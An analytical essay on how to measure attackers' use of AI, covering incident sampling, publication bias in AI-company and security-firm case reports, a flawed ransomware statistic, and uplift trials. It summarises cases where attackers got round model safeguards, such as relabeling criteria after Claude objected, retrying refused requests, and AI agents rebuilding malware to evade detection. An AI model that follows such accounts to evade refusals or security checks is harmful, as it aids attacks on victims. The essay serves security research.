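A random sample of break-ins would be more informative than even a very large collection of files that matched AI-related rules, such as Arctic Wolf's. Several incident response companies could combine their lists of the break-ins they investigated in one year, remove duplicates, and draw 1,000 at random. Before looking at any of them, the researchers would define AI use, for instance as any case where a model wrote or substantially rewrote any code the attackers used.

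Investigators will have recovered no code from some incidents. The researchers should report the number of these incidents rather than drop them, because attackers who delete their tools may also use AI differently. Edwards and colleagues faced a similar problem in the HIV survey, where 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test. They gave extra weight to tested participants who resembled those who had refused. Researchers could likewise give extra weight to incidents with recovered code that resemble those without it in type of attack and size of victim, although this would correct only for recorded differences.

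Two analysts would then label each incident without knowing which company had investigated it, what the other analyst had decided, or whether anyone had publicly described it as an AI attack. The researchers would mix in control incidents with known answers and remove the dates from every incident. Incidents from before ChatGPT would provide the human-written controls. For the AI-assisted controls, the researchers could use realistic attacks that security testers had carried out with AI, as well as cases with recovered logs. They would calculate sensitivity and specificity from the analysts' mistakes on the controls and publish both.

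The controls have to be whole incidents, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of files. If a test wrongly flags 3% of human-written files and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one file in 26% of incidents with ten files, all human-written.

The controls should also resemble the sampled incidents as closely as possible. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that the correction produces little bias if researchers measure the error rates on a simple random sample of the population they are studying. AI providers could search their stored replies for code from randomly chosen incidents, which might confirm some cases of AI use that the analysts had missed.

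Suppose the study used 1,000 human-written controls and 100 AI-assisted ones and, as in the earlier example, flagged 10% of incidents, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 97%. The estimate would again be 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 26%.

That interval accounts only for random error. Real attackers may hide their use of AI better than the people who made the controls, so the researchers should also publish estimates for other plausible error rates. With a sensitivity of 20%, for example, the same results would give an estimated prevalence of 41%. All of these estimates would apply only to break-ins that the companies investigated, not to those that victims handled themselves or never noticed.

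## Bias in case reports from AI companies and security firms

Researchers have no random sample of break-ins, so most public evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from case reports, in which an AI company or security firm describes misuse it found. A case report can contain details that a malware file can't, such as what an attacker asked a model to do over several months. But the company chooses which cases to publish, so readers who take them as typical can badly misjudge how attackers use AI.

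Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic calls its cases the "most notable and novel" it has identified. The chapter on cyber operations describes six groups in detail but does not give the total number of operations Anthropic investigated or estimate the share of misuse the company detects.

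### From an event to a published case

A company can publish a case only if it happened where the company could see it. The company must then detect the case, understand it, decide to publish it, and approve the account after any legal and commercial review. Some kinds of case are more likely than others to pass all these steps.

The first limit on a company's reports is what it can see. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do by hand, with another company's model or with ordinary hacking tools. It acknowledges this for influence operations, where it can see someone build a campaign but not what happens once the campaign goes live. The same limit affects its account of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that targeted Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers. Anthropic reports that the group used AI at every point in its operations,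 from building target lists to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. That may be true, but investigators who see an operation mainly through its Claude sessions will mostly see the work that involved AI. Limited visibility can therefore make AI seem more important to an operation than it was, as well as determine which cases a company finds.

Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on a wider range of evidence. Its May 2026 report uses Gemini records, the group's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant's cases come from victims who hire outside investigators, while Gemini's records include requests for help with attacks that may never take place. Using both sources picks up cases that one alone would miss, but a combined count would not represent a clearly defined population. OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse of its models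 and, like Anthropic, sees most clearly what happens on its own service.

Heavily automated operations are probably easier to detect than small-scale use. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule and other agents that made thousands of calls to a tool for taking programs apart. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair one function produces far less activity to notice. However, a skilled group may take more trouble to hide.

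Anthropic's detection misses some operations. The company identified a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators, All Eyes on Wagner. The campaign broadcast propaganda daily on a local radio station, so people could notice it without access to Claude. A break-in that the victim hasn't discovered is less likely to produce such a tip.

After Anthropic found the campaign, it built automated detections for similar operations. This is sensible, but it makes the next report more likely to contain cases like those in the last one.

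Long projects with plenty of context are also more likely to become case studies than brief requests for help, because investigators can understand them more easily. GTG-10007, for example, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. A single request to fix a script that copies files is much harder to interpret because it could come from a thief or an administrator.

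Anthropic's case studies look quite different from a broader group of its cases. Only 6% of the 832 banned accounts in its earlier study had used Claude for lateral movement, compared with at least two of the six groups in the September report. The 832 accounts were also selected, though less strictly.

Review is the last obstacle to publishing a case, because companies have to consider victims' privacy, police investigations and their own legal risks. For example, Anthropic describes victims as "an airline" or "a technology provider", which protects them but makes its account harder to check.

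Commercial interests can also influence what a company leaves out. Anthropic publishes some unflattering details. In the Central African case, Claude objected to scoring radio staff on their political loyalty, but the operator relabeled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Anthropic also publishes flattering details, such as Claude's refusal to name real people as militants. Readers can't judge whether this selection is fair because they can't see what the company omitted.

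Knowing how long each attacker used the model before the company noticed would be particularly useful, but disclosing this could embarrass the company. Anthropic reports that GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys. The company doesn't give a similar figure for every group, so we can't tell whether a month is unusually long.

### How 2% of cases can become half

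Novelty is a good reason to publish a case but a poor way to choose a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a company investigates 10,000 cases of misuse, of which 2% are highly autonomous, meaning that AI agents do most of the work without supervision. It publishes half of these, because they are new and alarming, but only 1% of the rest:

| | Investigated | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous | 200 | 100 |
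| Other | 9,800 | 98 |
| Share highly autonomous | 2% | 51% |

A reader who took the published accounts as typical would overestimate the share of highly autonomous cases by a factor of 25, even if every account were accurate.

The general rule uses odds, as in the earlier calculations about signs in source code:

published odds = true odds × (publication rate for autonomous cases / publication rate for other cases)

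Here the true odds that a case is autonomous are 2 to 98, and the publication rates differ by a factor of 50, so the published odds are about 1 to 1. Differences in detection can increase the distortion. If the company is also three times as likely to detect autonomous cases as others, the combined factor is 150, and autonomous cases would make up 2% of all cases but about 75% of published ones.

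Readers who know the factor can work backward from the published share. If half of the published cases are highly autonomous, the true share could be any of these:

| How much likelier autonomous cases are to be detected and published | True share |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 150 times | 0.7% |

Companies don't usually publish the numbers needed to calculate this factor, so readers can't choose between the rows.

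Trends are just as difficult to interpret, because a change in what the company publishes can look almost the same as a change in the true share. If the true share in the example doubled from 2% to 4%, the published share would rise from 51% to 68%. If the true share stayed at 2% but the company halved the rate at which it published ordinary cases, the published share would rise to 67%.

Anthropic reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. That may well be true of the published cases, but they were selected as the most notable, so it isn't an estimate for misuse in general. For the same reason, the cases can't establish Anthropic's other conclusion, that AI's role in such operations has become increasingly autonomous, though this could be true of misuse in general.

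Anthropic also reports that people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises, which is evidence against assuming that the most autonomous operations are the worst. It says attackers still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them.

Companies also select which details of a case to report. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

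These figures show what the group could do at its fastest. Estimating its typical speed would require the times for its other break-ins and the number of failed attempts. It is also unclear how many people the label GTG-50014 covers, so this could count as one case or several.

Google's reports favor novelty too. The first finding in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* is that an attacker had a previously unknown exploit that Google believes AI helped develop, the first such case it had identified. The titles of its reports suggest steady escalation. Google Threat Intelligence Group published "From Prompting to Autonomy" in September 2026 and "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" in November. Both titles may be justified, but a company that publishes several reports a year has to find something new for each one.

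Companies can easily turn a single case into a general claim. SecurityBrief US quotes Google's team as saying that one operation "marks a critical evolution in threat actor methodology". One operation can show that a new method exists, but further cases are needed to show that attackers in general have adopted it.

Claims to be first show the same bias. Recorded Future counts four reports of "first-ever" AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025. They covered MalTerminal, LameHug, PromptLock and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted. MalTerminal and PromptLock have no known victims.

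News coverage adds another round of selection. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, complains that every attack involving AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing isn't news. He exaggerates, since many cases of AI use go unnoticed, but he is right that people hear more about attacks known to involve AI than about ordinary ones.

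### Reasons to alarm and reasons to reassure

Security firms mainly see attacks on their own customers, and most sell protection against the threats they describe. Sometimes they promote a product in the same text as the warning. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announces the November report, mentions both the shift to autonomous attacks and a Google product that uses Gemini to defend against them in its one-sentence description.

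Companies that sell protection have a reason to alarm people who haven't bought it and to reassure existing customers. Unit 42 reassures its customers by saying that its products blocked every AI-linked sample that would otherwise have reached them. A company can also do both at once. Google says that the attacker with the new exploit planned to use it widely, and that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. That is possible, but outsiders can't confirm that the attack would otherwise have happened.

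AI companies have mixed incentives when reporting misuse. A report is embarrassing, but it also suggests that the company's model is powerful and its investigators are vigilant. These incentives are a reason to ask for the numbers behind a finding, though they don't show that it is false.

The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. Hutchins objects that CrowdStrike names only a handful of attackers who used AI. He also points out that the average time intruders take to move beyond the first computer has been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the continuing fall isn't good evidence of AI's effect.

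The number of attacks attributed to AI-enabled attackers can also rise simply because a company learns more about the attackers. Suppose a company tracks ten groups that each carry out 100 attacks a year. Last year it knew that one group used AI, and this year it learns that a second does too. The count doubles from 100 to 200, even if neither group has changed its methods. It also includes attacks in which those groups didn't use AI.

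Experts disagree about how common AI use is among attackers. The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence team, who was referring to use "in some capacity". Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that most attackers aren't adopting generative AI, at least not yet, because they can buy better ready-made criminal services.

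Both men have unusually good access to evidence about attackers, but they may be talking about different things. Translating a phishing email counts as using AI in some capacity, but it hardly changes how an attack works. Hultquist says "assume", which is accurate because he gives no count. Hutchins bases his view on what he has seen himself, which probably doesn't include many of attackers' private conversations with chatbots.

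Researchers who don't sell security products can help check companies' claims. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, questions marketers' claims of an AI revolution in cybercrime. It argues that criminals usually innovate because a source of income has closed, not because a new technology has appeared. But this is a historical argument about motives, not a measure of how many criminals use AI now.

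### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. They reached this widely repeated figure by labeling attackers instead of attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

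Elsewhere, the paper makes the more modest claim that groups that used AI were responsible for 80.83% of recorded attacks (2,272 of 2,811). The researchers labeled eight groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by each of them. The count therefore includes all 815 LockBit attacks in 2024, whether or not anyone used AI in them. LockBit also rents its ransomware to other criminals, so one customer's use of a chatbot is weak evidence that the others used one. If the eight groups had used AI in one out of ten of their attacks, those AI-assisted attacks would have made up about 8% of all recorded attacks.

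The evidence for the labels is also weak. The reference for Akira, which accounts for 314 attacks, is a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. A prediction about 2025 can't show that Akira used AI in 2024. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered. Both date from 2017, and WannaCry spread automatically through a flaw in file-sharing software, without needing AI.

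The figure of 2,811 attacks, presented as the total for all ransomware, appears to include only ten groups and only one of the two years. A separate table in the paper lists the ten leading "AI associated" ransomware groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Two of the ten, Play and Medusa, carried out 539 of those attacks. The 80% is therefore the share carried out by the other eight groups, and it would be the same if no one had used AI.

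TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the paper's findings "almost complete nonsense". He said he monitored many of the groups and the claim about them was untrue. Hutchins said he had laughed at the title and then harder at the method. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated in response to recent reviews.

Michael Siegel, the paper's first author, replied that the team was working on a new version as fast as possible. He said its main points were that ransomware attacks increasingly use AI, that we need to find a way to measure this use, and that companies can take steps to prepare. The second point is reasonable, but it undermines the first, because we can't know that the use of AI is growing without a way to measure it.

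Beaumont's claim that the groups weren't using AI is also hard to verify. He may know their operations well without knowing how they write their code. But the researchers published the percentage, so they were responsible for providing evidence for it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 report

In a November 2025 report, Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign and attributed it to Chinese state actors who had bypassed Claude Code's safeguards. According to Recorded Future, critics objected to the suggestion that AI had run the whole campaign, because people still had to intervene at certain decision points, in about 10% of the work.

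Recorded Future rates AI malware on a five-level maturity scale. It calls this campaign the only known example of level four, where AI plans and carries out several steps with a person involved. At level five, agents would manage entire campaigns without human oversight. Recorded Future also describes the case as "highly contested" and says that security companies tend to make stronger claims than anyone can independently verify.

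The objection about human involvement concerns how to describe the campaign, and doesn't show that it never happened. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't measure how much each contribution mattered. If people made one decision in ten, but those decisions included whom to attack and what to steal, they were still in charge, even if AI did most of the work.

A more serious problem is that the report is hard to verify, because readers who can't examine the logs have to trust Anthropic's judgment about how much the model did. In September 2026, the company said that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, which is compatible with the critics' point about human involvement. But Anthropic also says that the operating model from November has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. To assess that claim, we would need to know how many attackers of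 each class it investigated and how many of them worked this way.

Recorded Future also has a commercial interest. It ends its skeptical account by inviting readers to watch a video about how it can help them track AI malware.

### What companies know, and what others can check

There is still a good case for publishing selected reports, because the companies hold evidence that nobody else has. For instance, Anthropic linked about 70 apparently independent news sites to one Claude account and closed the account before the sites had built much of an audience. An outside researcher might have connected the sites through their shared hosting, but wouldn't have seen the instructions for rewriting the same story with opposite political slants.

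Secrecy can also protect people. An airline may still be repairing the weakness that let attackers in, and naming the airline could attract others. Publishing the exact signals that expose an attacker would help later attackers avoid leaving them, and an early announcement could spoil a police investigation.

Defenders don't always need a representative sample. A hotel company that learns how attackers hijacked guest WiFi can protect itself even if only one group has ever done it. The bias does harm mainly when people estimate how common a threat is from reports meant as warnings.

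Companies can keep some details secret and still publish claims that others can test. The account of GTG-20006 contains a mixture:

| Claim | Who else could check it |
|---|---|
| The group hijacked hotel WiFi to deliver malware | Microsoft, which published a report on the method in July 2026 |
| The group is probably Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group | Governments and companies that track Midnight Blizzard |
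| It stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | The authority, which Anthropic doesn't name |
| AI agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Companies with successive versions could confirm the changes, but not who made them |
| AI automated much of the operation | Only Anthropic and the attackers have most of the evidence |

According to Anthropic, the group had broken into at least three companies that manage hotel WiFi and redirected guests to its own servers, where fake prompts tried to get them to install malware. Microsoft had described this method of theft and delivery, under the name CaptiveCrunch, about two months before Anthropic published its account. Microsoft's report is useful corroboration because it can't have been based on Anthropic's published report.

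Two companies' accounts are the strongest evidence when neither company relied on the other. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, so the two companies might have exchanged information privately. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if, for example, both had worked from the same list of server addresses. Both companies could easily state in their reports whether they found the servers independently.

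The corroboration also covers only part of the case. Anthropic cites Microsoft for how the attackers stole data and delivered malware. This makes the rest of its account more credible, but doesn't confirm that Claude rebuilt the malware or that the same group stole the design of a drone's vision system. Anthropic is careful to add "at least in theory" to one of its more dramatic conclusions, that capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. The account would be more informative if Anthropic reported how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long this took, and how often the new version escaped detection.

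The Central African case shows another way to corroborate a report. All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the radio station independently and confirmed the identities of people in the network. Its evidence came from outside Claude, so it could reveal things that Anthropic's records couldn't. Victims can corroborate reports of cybercrime in the same way. A company that won't let a reporter use its name might still let the reporter state that it confirmed the theft.

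### What a case report should disclose

Most of the missing information isn't secret in any obvious way. These disclosures would make case reports much easier to interpret:

| Disclosure | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Number of operations investigated and number published, by level of autonomy | How far the published cases differ from the rest |
| The rule for choosing cases | Whether a trend could come from a change in the rule |
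| How the company found each case | How often its own detection failed and someone else noticed |
| Dates of first misuse, detection and ban | How quickly the company responds |
| Separate counts of organizations considered, attacked, breached and robbed | How much the attackers achieved |
| The source of each important claim | Whether it comes from logs, a victim or an attacker's boast |
| The parts of the operation the company couldn't see | How much of the attack might not have involved its model |
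| File hashes and server addresses, with dates | Whether their own records match |
| Related products, and later corrections | What the company stands to gain, and what it got wrong |

Anthropic sometimes separates successful intrusions from attempts, and attackers' claims from established facts. For GTG-50029, it reports 42 targets and says the attacker got inside at least 14 of them. Its figure of "more than 20" organizations for GTG-20006 is less useful because it includes some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. Anthropic also attributes to the attackers the claim that they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Someone summarizing the report carelessly could present that claim as fact.

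Anthropic rates the impact of each influence operation on the six-category Breakout Scale. It put the Central African radio campaign in category four because state-aligned material reached the public through FM radio and local news outlets. The network of 70 news sites published at least 8,913 articles but was put in category two, because there was no sign that it had spread beyond its own sites and accounts. A reader who saw only the number of articles might think the news network was more serious. The cyber cases have no comparable scale, so readers have to compare gigabytes in one case with stolen tokens in another.

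A company worried about revealing too much could round its totals or publish them a few months late. It could also let an independent examiner see a random sample of the unpublished cases and report how they differ from the published ones. Even a single line of totals would help. In the invented example, a reader who knew that the company had found 200 highly autonomous cases among 10,000 would not think that such cases made up half of all misuse.

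## From evidence of AI use to an estimate of uplift

Even with a perfect count of AI-assisted break-ins, we wouldn't know how many of them AI made possible. For that we need the uplift, which is the attacker's result with AI minus the result the same attacker would have had without it. The attack without AI never happened, so no file, log or server contains a record of it.

Suppose an attacker used a coding agent to break into ten companies. With free hacking tools and no AI, the attacker might have broken into eight of them, which makes the uplift two break-ins. Or the attacker might have given up on the first day, which makes the uplift ten. The recovered files could be identical in both cases.

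What an attacker would have achieved without AI depends on their other options, such as writing code by hand, copying it from a public repository, buying malware, or hiring a programmer. If a model writes a password stealer for someone who could have rented one, the uplift may be no more than the rental fee they saved.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic describes uplift as a boost in capability, or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". These are different quantities, because an attacker can gain an ability and never harm anyone with it. The company's September 2026 report has striking examples of speed, scale and depth, but each needs a comparison:

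| Measure | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours | Times for the same people's break-ins before they used AI |
| Scale | The criminal known as frkoo downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys | The number he could have searched with ordinary scripts |
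| Depth | One automated workflow of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, produced over a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month | The number its members would have found with their usual tools |

The second example is weak evidence of uplift from AI. frkoo's system ran on ten rented cloud servers and found the secrets with TruffleHog, a search tool that doesn't need a language model. Claude may have helped him build the system, but ordinary software could do the downloading and searching.

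The third is more impressive, since finding new vulnerabilities takes expertise. But these were "possible" findings, and the group already had some expertise. One of its undergraduates had interned at a security company.

For a baseline, Anthropic relies on general comparisons with the past, such as its judgment that campaigns like these would once have required teams of operators. Its investigators have seen many attacks, so their judgment deserves some weight, but they don't say how large a team was needed or how many hours a comparable campaign took.

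Some of these attackers' earlier attacks could provide a better baseline. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which was spying on governments long before ChatGPT. GTG-50020 broke into hotel booking and financial platforms before it moved on to AI companies. Investigators could compare a group's early and recent attacks if they knew which ones involved AI. But the attackers would also have gained experience in the meantime, so AI wouldn't explain the whole difference.

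Depth is the hardest of the three to measure. Guru and colleagues found patterns in the 832 accounts they studied that cast doubt on judging how dangerous someone is by their technical sophistication or the breadth of their techniques, so counting the different techniques an attacker uses may be a poor measure of depth.

### FunkSec's seven builds

Unit 42 considers FunkSec's pace of seven ransomware builds in six days a sign of AI assistance, because at that pace making a new variant seems more like writing a prompt than developing software.

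A build is what a compiler produces each time a programmer runs it, so compiling once after fixing a bug and again after editing the ransom note makes two builds. FunkSec is written in Rust, which is known for compiling slowly, but a program of this kind should still compile in minutes. Seven builds in six days is therefore an ordinary pace for one person without AI. The changing project names don't make the pace more remarkable, because renaming a project takes seconds.

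We would learn more from the amount of new code in each build. Unit 42 reports that the variants disable Windows Defender and delete Windows' recovery copies of files in similar ways. If the last build differs from the first only in its name and settings, a person could easily have made all seven without AI. If it has thousands of lines of new, working code, the pace would be much better evidence of AI, as it was for VoidLink. Researchers who have the samples could compare them function by function.

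Other researchers had already concluded that a model wrote part of FunkSec, so Unit 42 doesn't depend on the dates to show that the developer used AI. But Unit 42 also suggests, based on the pace, that AI speeds up ransomware development, and the headline of Kovacs' article presents this suggestion as fact. The reasoning is circular if the pace is also used as evidence that the developer used AI. To measure the effect, we would need to know how quickly this developer worked without a model.

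Faster programming also doesn't speed up the whole attack by the same factor. Suppose an extortion attack takes 100 hours, 20 of them spent writing code. If a model makes the programming ten times faster, the coding takes two hours and the whole attack takes 82, which makes the attack only about 1.2 times faster.

### What a session log can narrow down

Session logs are much better than build dates for measuring how long the work took with AI. Suppose a log shows that an attacker built a tool with a coding agent in 10 hours. Without AI, an experienced programmer might have needed 20 hours and a beginner 200. The speed-up is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so if we don't know how skilled the attacker is, it could be anything from 2 to 20 times.

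A more complete log would hardly help:

| Evidence | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with gaps | 8–12 | 20–200 | 1.7–25 times |
| Complete log | 10 | 20–200 | 2–20 times |
| Complete log, plus a test of similar programmers without AI | 10 | 60–100 | 6–10 times |

Recovering every missing session removes the uncertainty about the ten hours, but the estimated time without AI still spans a factor of ten. To narrow that range, researchers have to learn about the attacker's skill or watch similar people do the same job.

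The result also depends on whether we count the agent's time or the attacker's. If the agent ran for ten hours but the attacker worked for only one of them, the human effort fell by a factor of 20 to 200. If the attacker could never have finished the tool alone, the uplift is the whole tool and can't be expressed as a speed-up.

Logs contain some clues about what the attacker could have done alone. An operator who asks what an error message means, or can't explain a step when the agent asks, probably couldn't have done that step alone that day. Anthropic reports that operators in the ShinyHunters cases often left the details to the AI and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. But, as with the vague prompts in the OALABS logs, this doesn't prove they couldn't have done the work themselves.

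An agent's refusals may also be informative, because they briefly force the attacker to work without it. If the attacker types the command by hand a minute later, the agent was saving little more than typing. If the attacker makes no progress until the agent cooperates again, the agent was probably essential. However, the attacker may have asked another chatbot in the meantime.

Researchers can also look for errors that the model introduced. The time spent fixing them is already counted in the ten hours, but errors that remain make the tool worse. A program that took ten hours to build and fails half the time isn't equivalent to a reliable one that took 60, so a fair comparison requires both to be of the same quality.

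Finally, logs can help establish whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic describes how GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The attack worked on at least four victims' sites. This is good evidence of what the hacktivist achieved with AI, but we still don't know whether they could have done the same without it, or would have found another way in.

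*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from CrowdStrike in which an attacker chose a health care organization in Argentina and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a website's database. Free programs that search for such flaws existed long before language models. To estimate the uplift, researchers could give one of those programs to people with little experience and count how many broke into a copy of the website within 90 minutes.

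### Trials with and without AI

A randomized controlled trial can supply the missing comparison, though only for a group. Researchers decide at random who may use AI, so the two groups should be similar in skill and motivation. The difference between their average results estimates the average uplift.

The research organization RAND ran such a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each a series of steps to complete from beginning to end.

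The effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about uplift on difficult attacks.

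A statistically insignificant result doesn't mean there was no effect. Suppose about half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and about half of those novices finished the chain. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would then be about 22 percentage points. An observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40.

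Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. If criminals respond the same way, AI may increase the number of people who attempt an attack. A trial can't measure this effect when the researchers have recruited every participant to try.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't statistically significant either. They may also be biased, because random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start but doesn't ensure that the people who finish are similar. If AI enables weaker participants to finish when they otherwise wouldn't have, but slowly, they lower the AI group's average speed and the comparison underestimates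 the speed-up.

Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had requests refused, and 40% of that half needed at least three further attempts. Attackers who use models with fewer restrictions might gain more.

The trial's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published four weeks after the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and access to chatbots from August 2025.

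This second study did not compare human participants with and without AI, so it isn't a trial of uplift. But people without AI had almost never solved the harder challenges, and now anyone able to install and run Claude Code apparently could. That implies a very large uplift for novices on these tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that an uplift estimate needs a date and a description of the tool, since a chatbot that gives advice and an agent that runs commands can produce completely different results.

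### Do novices or experts gain more?

One view is that AI mainly helps novices, because it supplies knowledge that experts already have. The other is that it mainly helps experts, because they know what to ask for and can recognize a wrong answer. The RAND trial slightly favors the first view, and two smaller studies support it more strongly.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested 38 novices on eight tasks of the kind a low-skilled attacker might try. In 101 attempts, people who had code written by a model got 0.88 steps further on average than people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Internet access alone is a useful baseline because a real attacker without AI would still have a search engine.

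A second analysis compared the groups task by task. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think eight tasks were probably too few.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this could be luck. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, the lowest group would include some who had a bad day and would tend to improve on the next task anyway. Experts had also checked that the steps of each task were feasible, whereas a criminal has to come up with a workable plan.

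*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied people using language models for reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a compiled program does. Attackers use reverse engineering to look for vulnerabilities, and defenders use it to analyze malware. The 24 novices and 24 experts in the experiment made 1,517 requests to the models in 109 hours of recorded work. A conference summary by Basque (2026) reports that the models, mainly by summarizing what each function did, doubled the rate at which novices understood the software and brought them to the level of the experts, who hardly improved.

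A hacking contest provides evidence for the opposite view. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges, run by the training company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse.

But the teams chose whether to use agents. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams in another Hack The Box contest used AI agents, while most of the teams that most needed help didn't use them. If the best teams are also the most eager to try new tools, teams with agents will score higher even if the agents contribute nothing. The beginners who turn to an agent may also be those already struggling. Comparing teams of similar experience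 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hack The Box also uses the results in *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, a page addressed to security executives who might buy its training.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) instead compares 41 participants who worked with AI in a live university contest with autonomous agents that attempted the same new challenges. This comparison can show what the people contribute, but to measure what AI contributes, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some contestants to work without it.

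The two views may each be right about different tasks. A beginner can benefit immediately from a short script or an explanation of a function, because it is easy to see whether it helps. A large project needs someone who can find faults in code that appears to work, which fits Talos's finding that attackers' skill still largely determined what they achieved. The answer also depends on how we measure the gain. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 28% and an expert's from 80% to 85%, the novice has gained more, but the expert is still about three times as likely to succeed.

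The baseline may be changing. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's security competitions. They report a gap of 43 percentage points in improvement rates between groups from before and after AI, and warn that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. The competitions and their entrants may also have changed in other ways. But if beginners learn less because they rely on AI, their results without it will get worse, and their measured uplift will grow even if their results with AI stay the same.

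### From a practice target to a crime

Participants in a hacking trial know that their target has a weakness and that somebody has checked the solution, but a criminal may spend days on a system that has no usable flaw. Even if AI makes the break-in easy, the crime may still not be profitable, because the criminal also has to avoid detection, find something worth stealing, turn it into money and escape arrest.

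The practice systems in RAND's studies had no active defenders either. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding people who can detect and counter the attack, although they acknowledge that this is expensive and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

Some differences between trials and real attacks would make real uplift larger than a trial suggests. A criminal can attack thousands of organizations and needs only a few to be vulnerable. If AI raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, an attacker with 1,000 targets would break into ten more. A trial with 157 participants would have almost no chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference.

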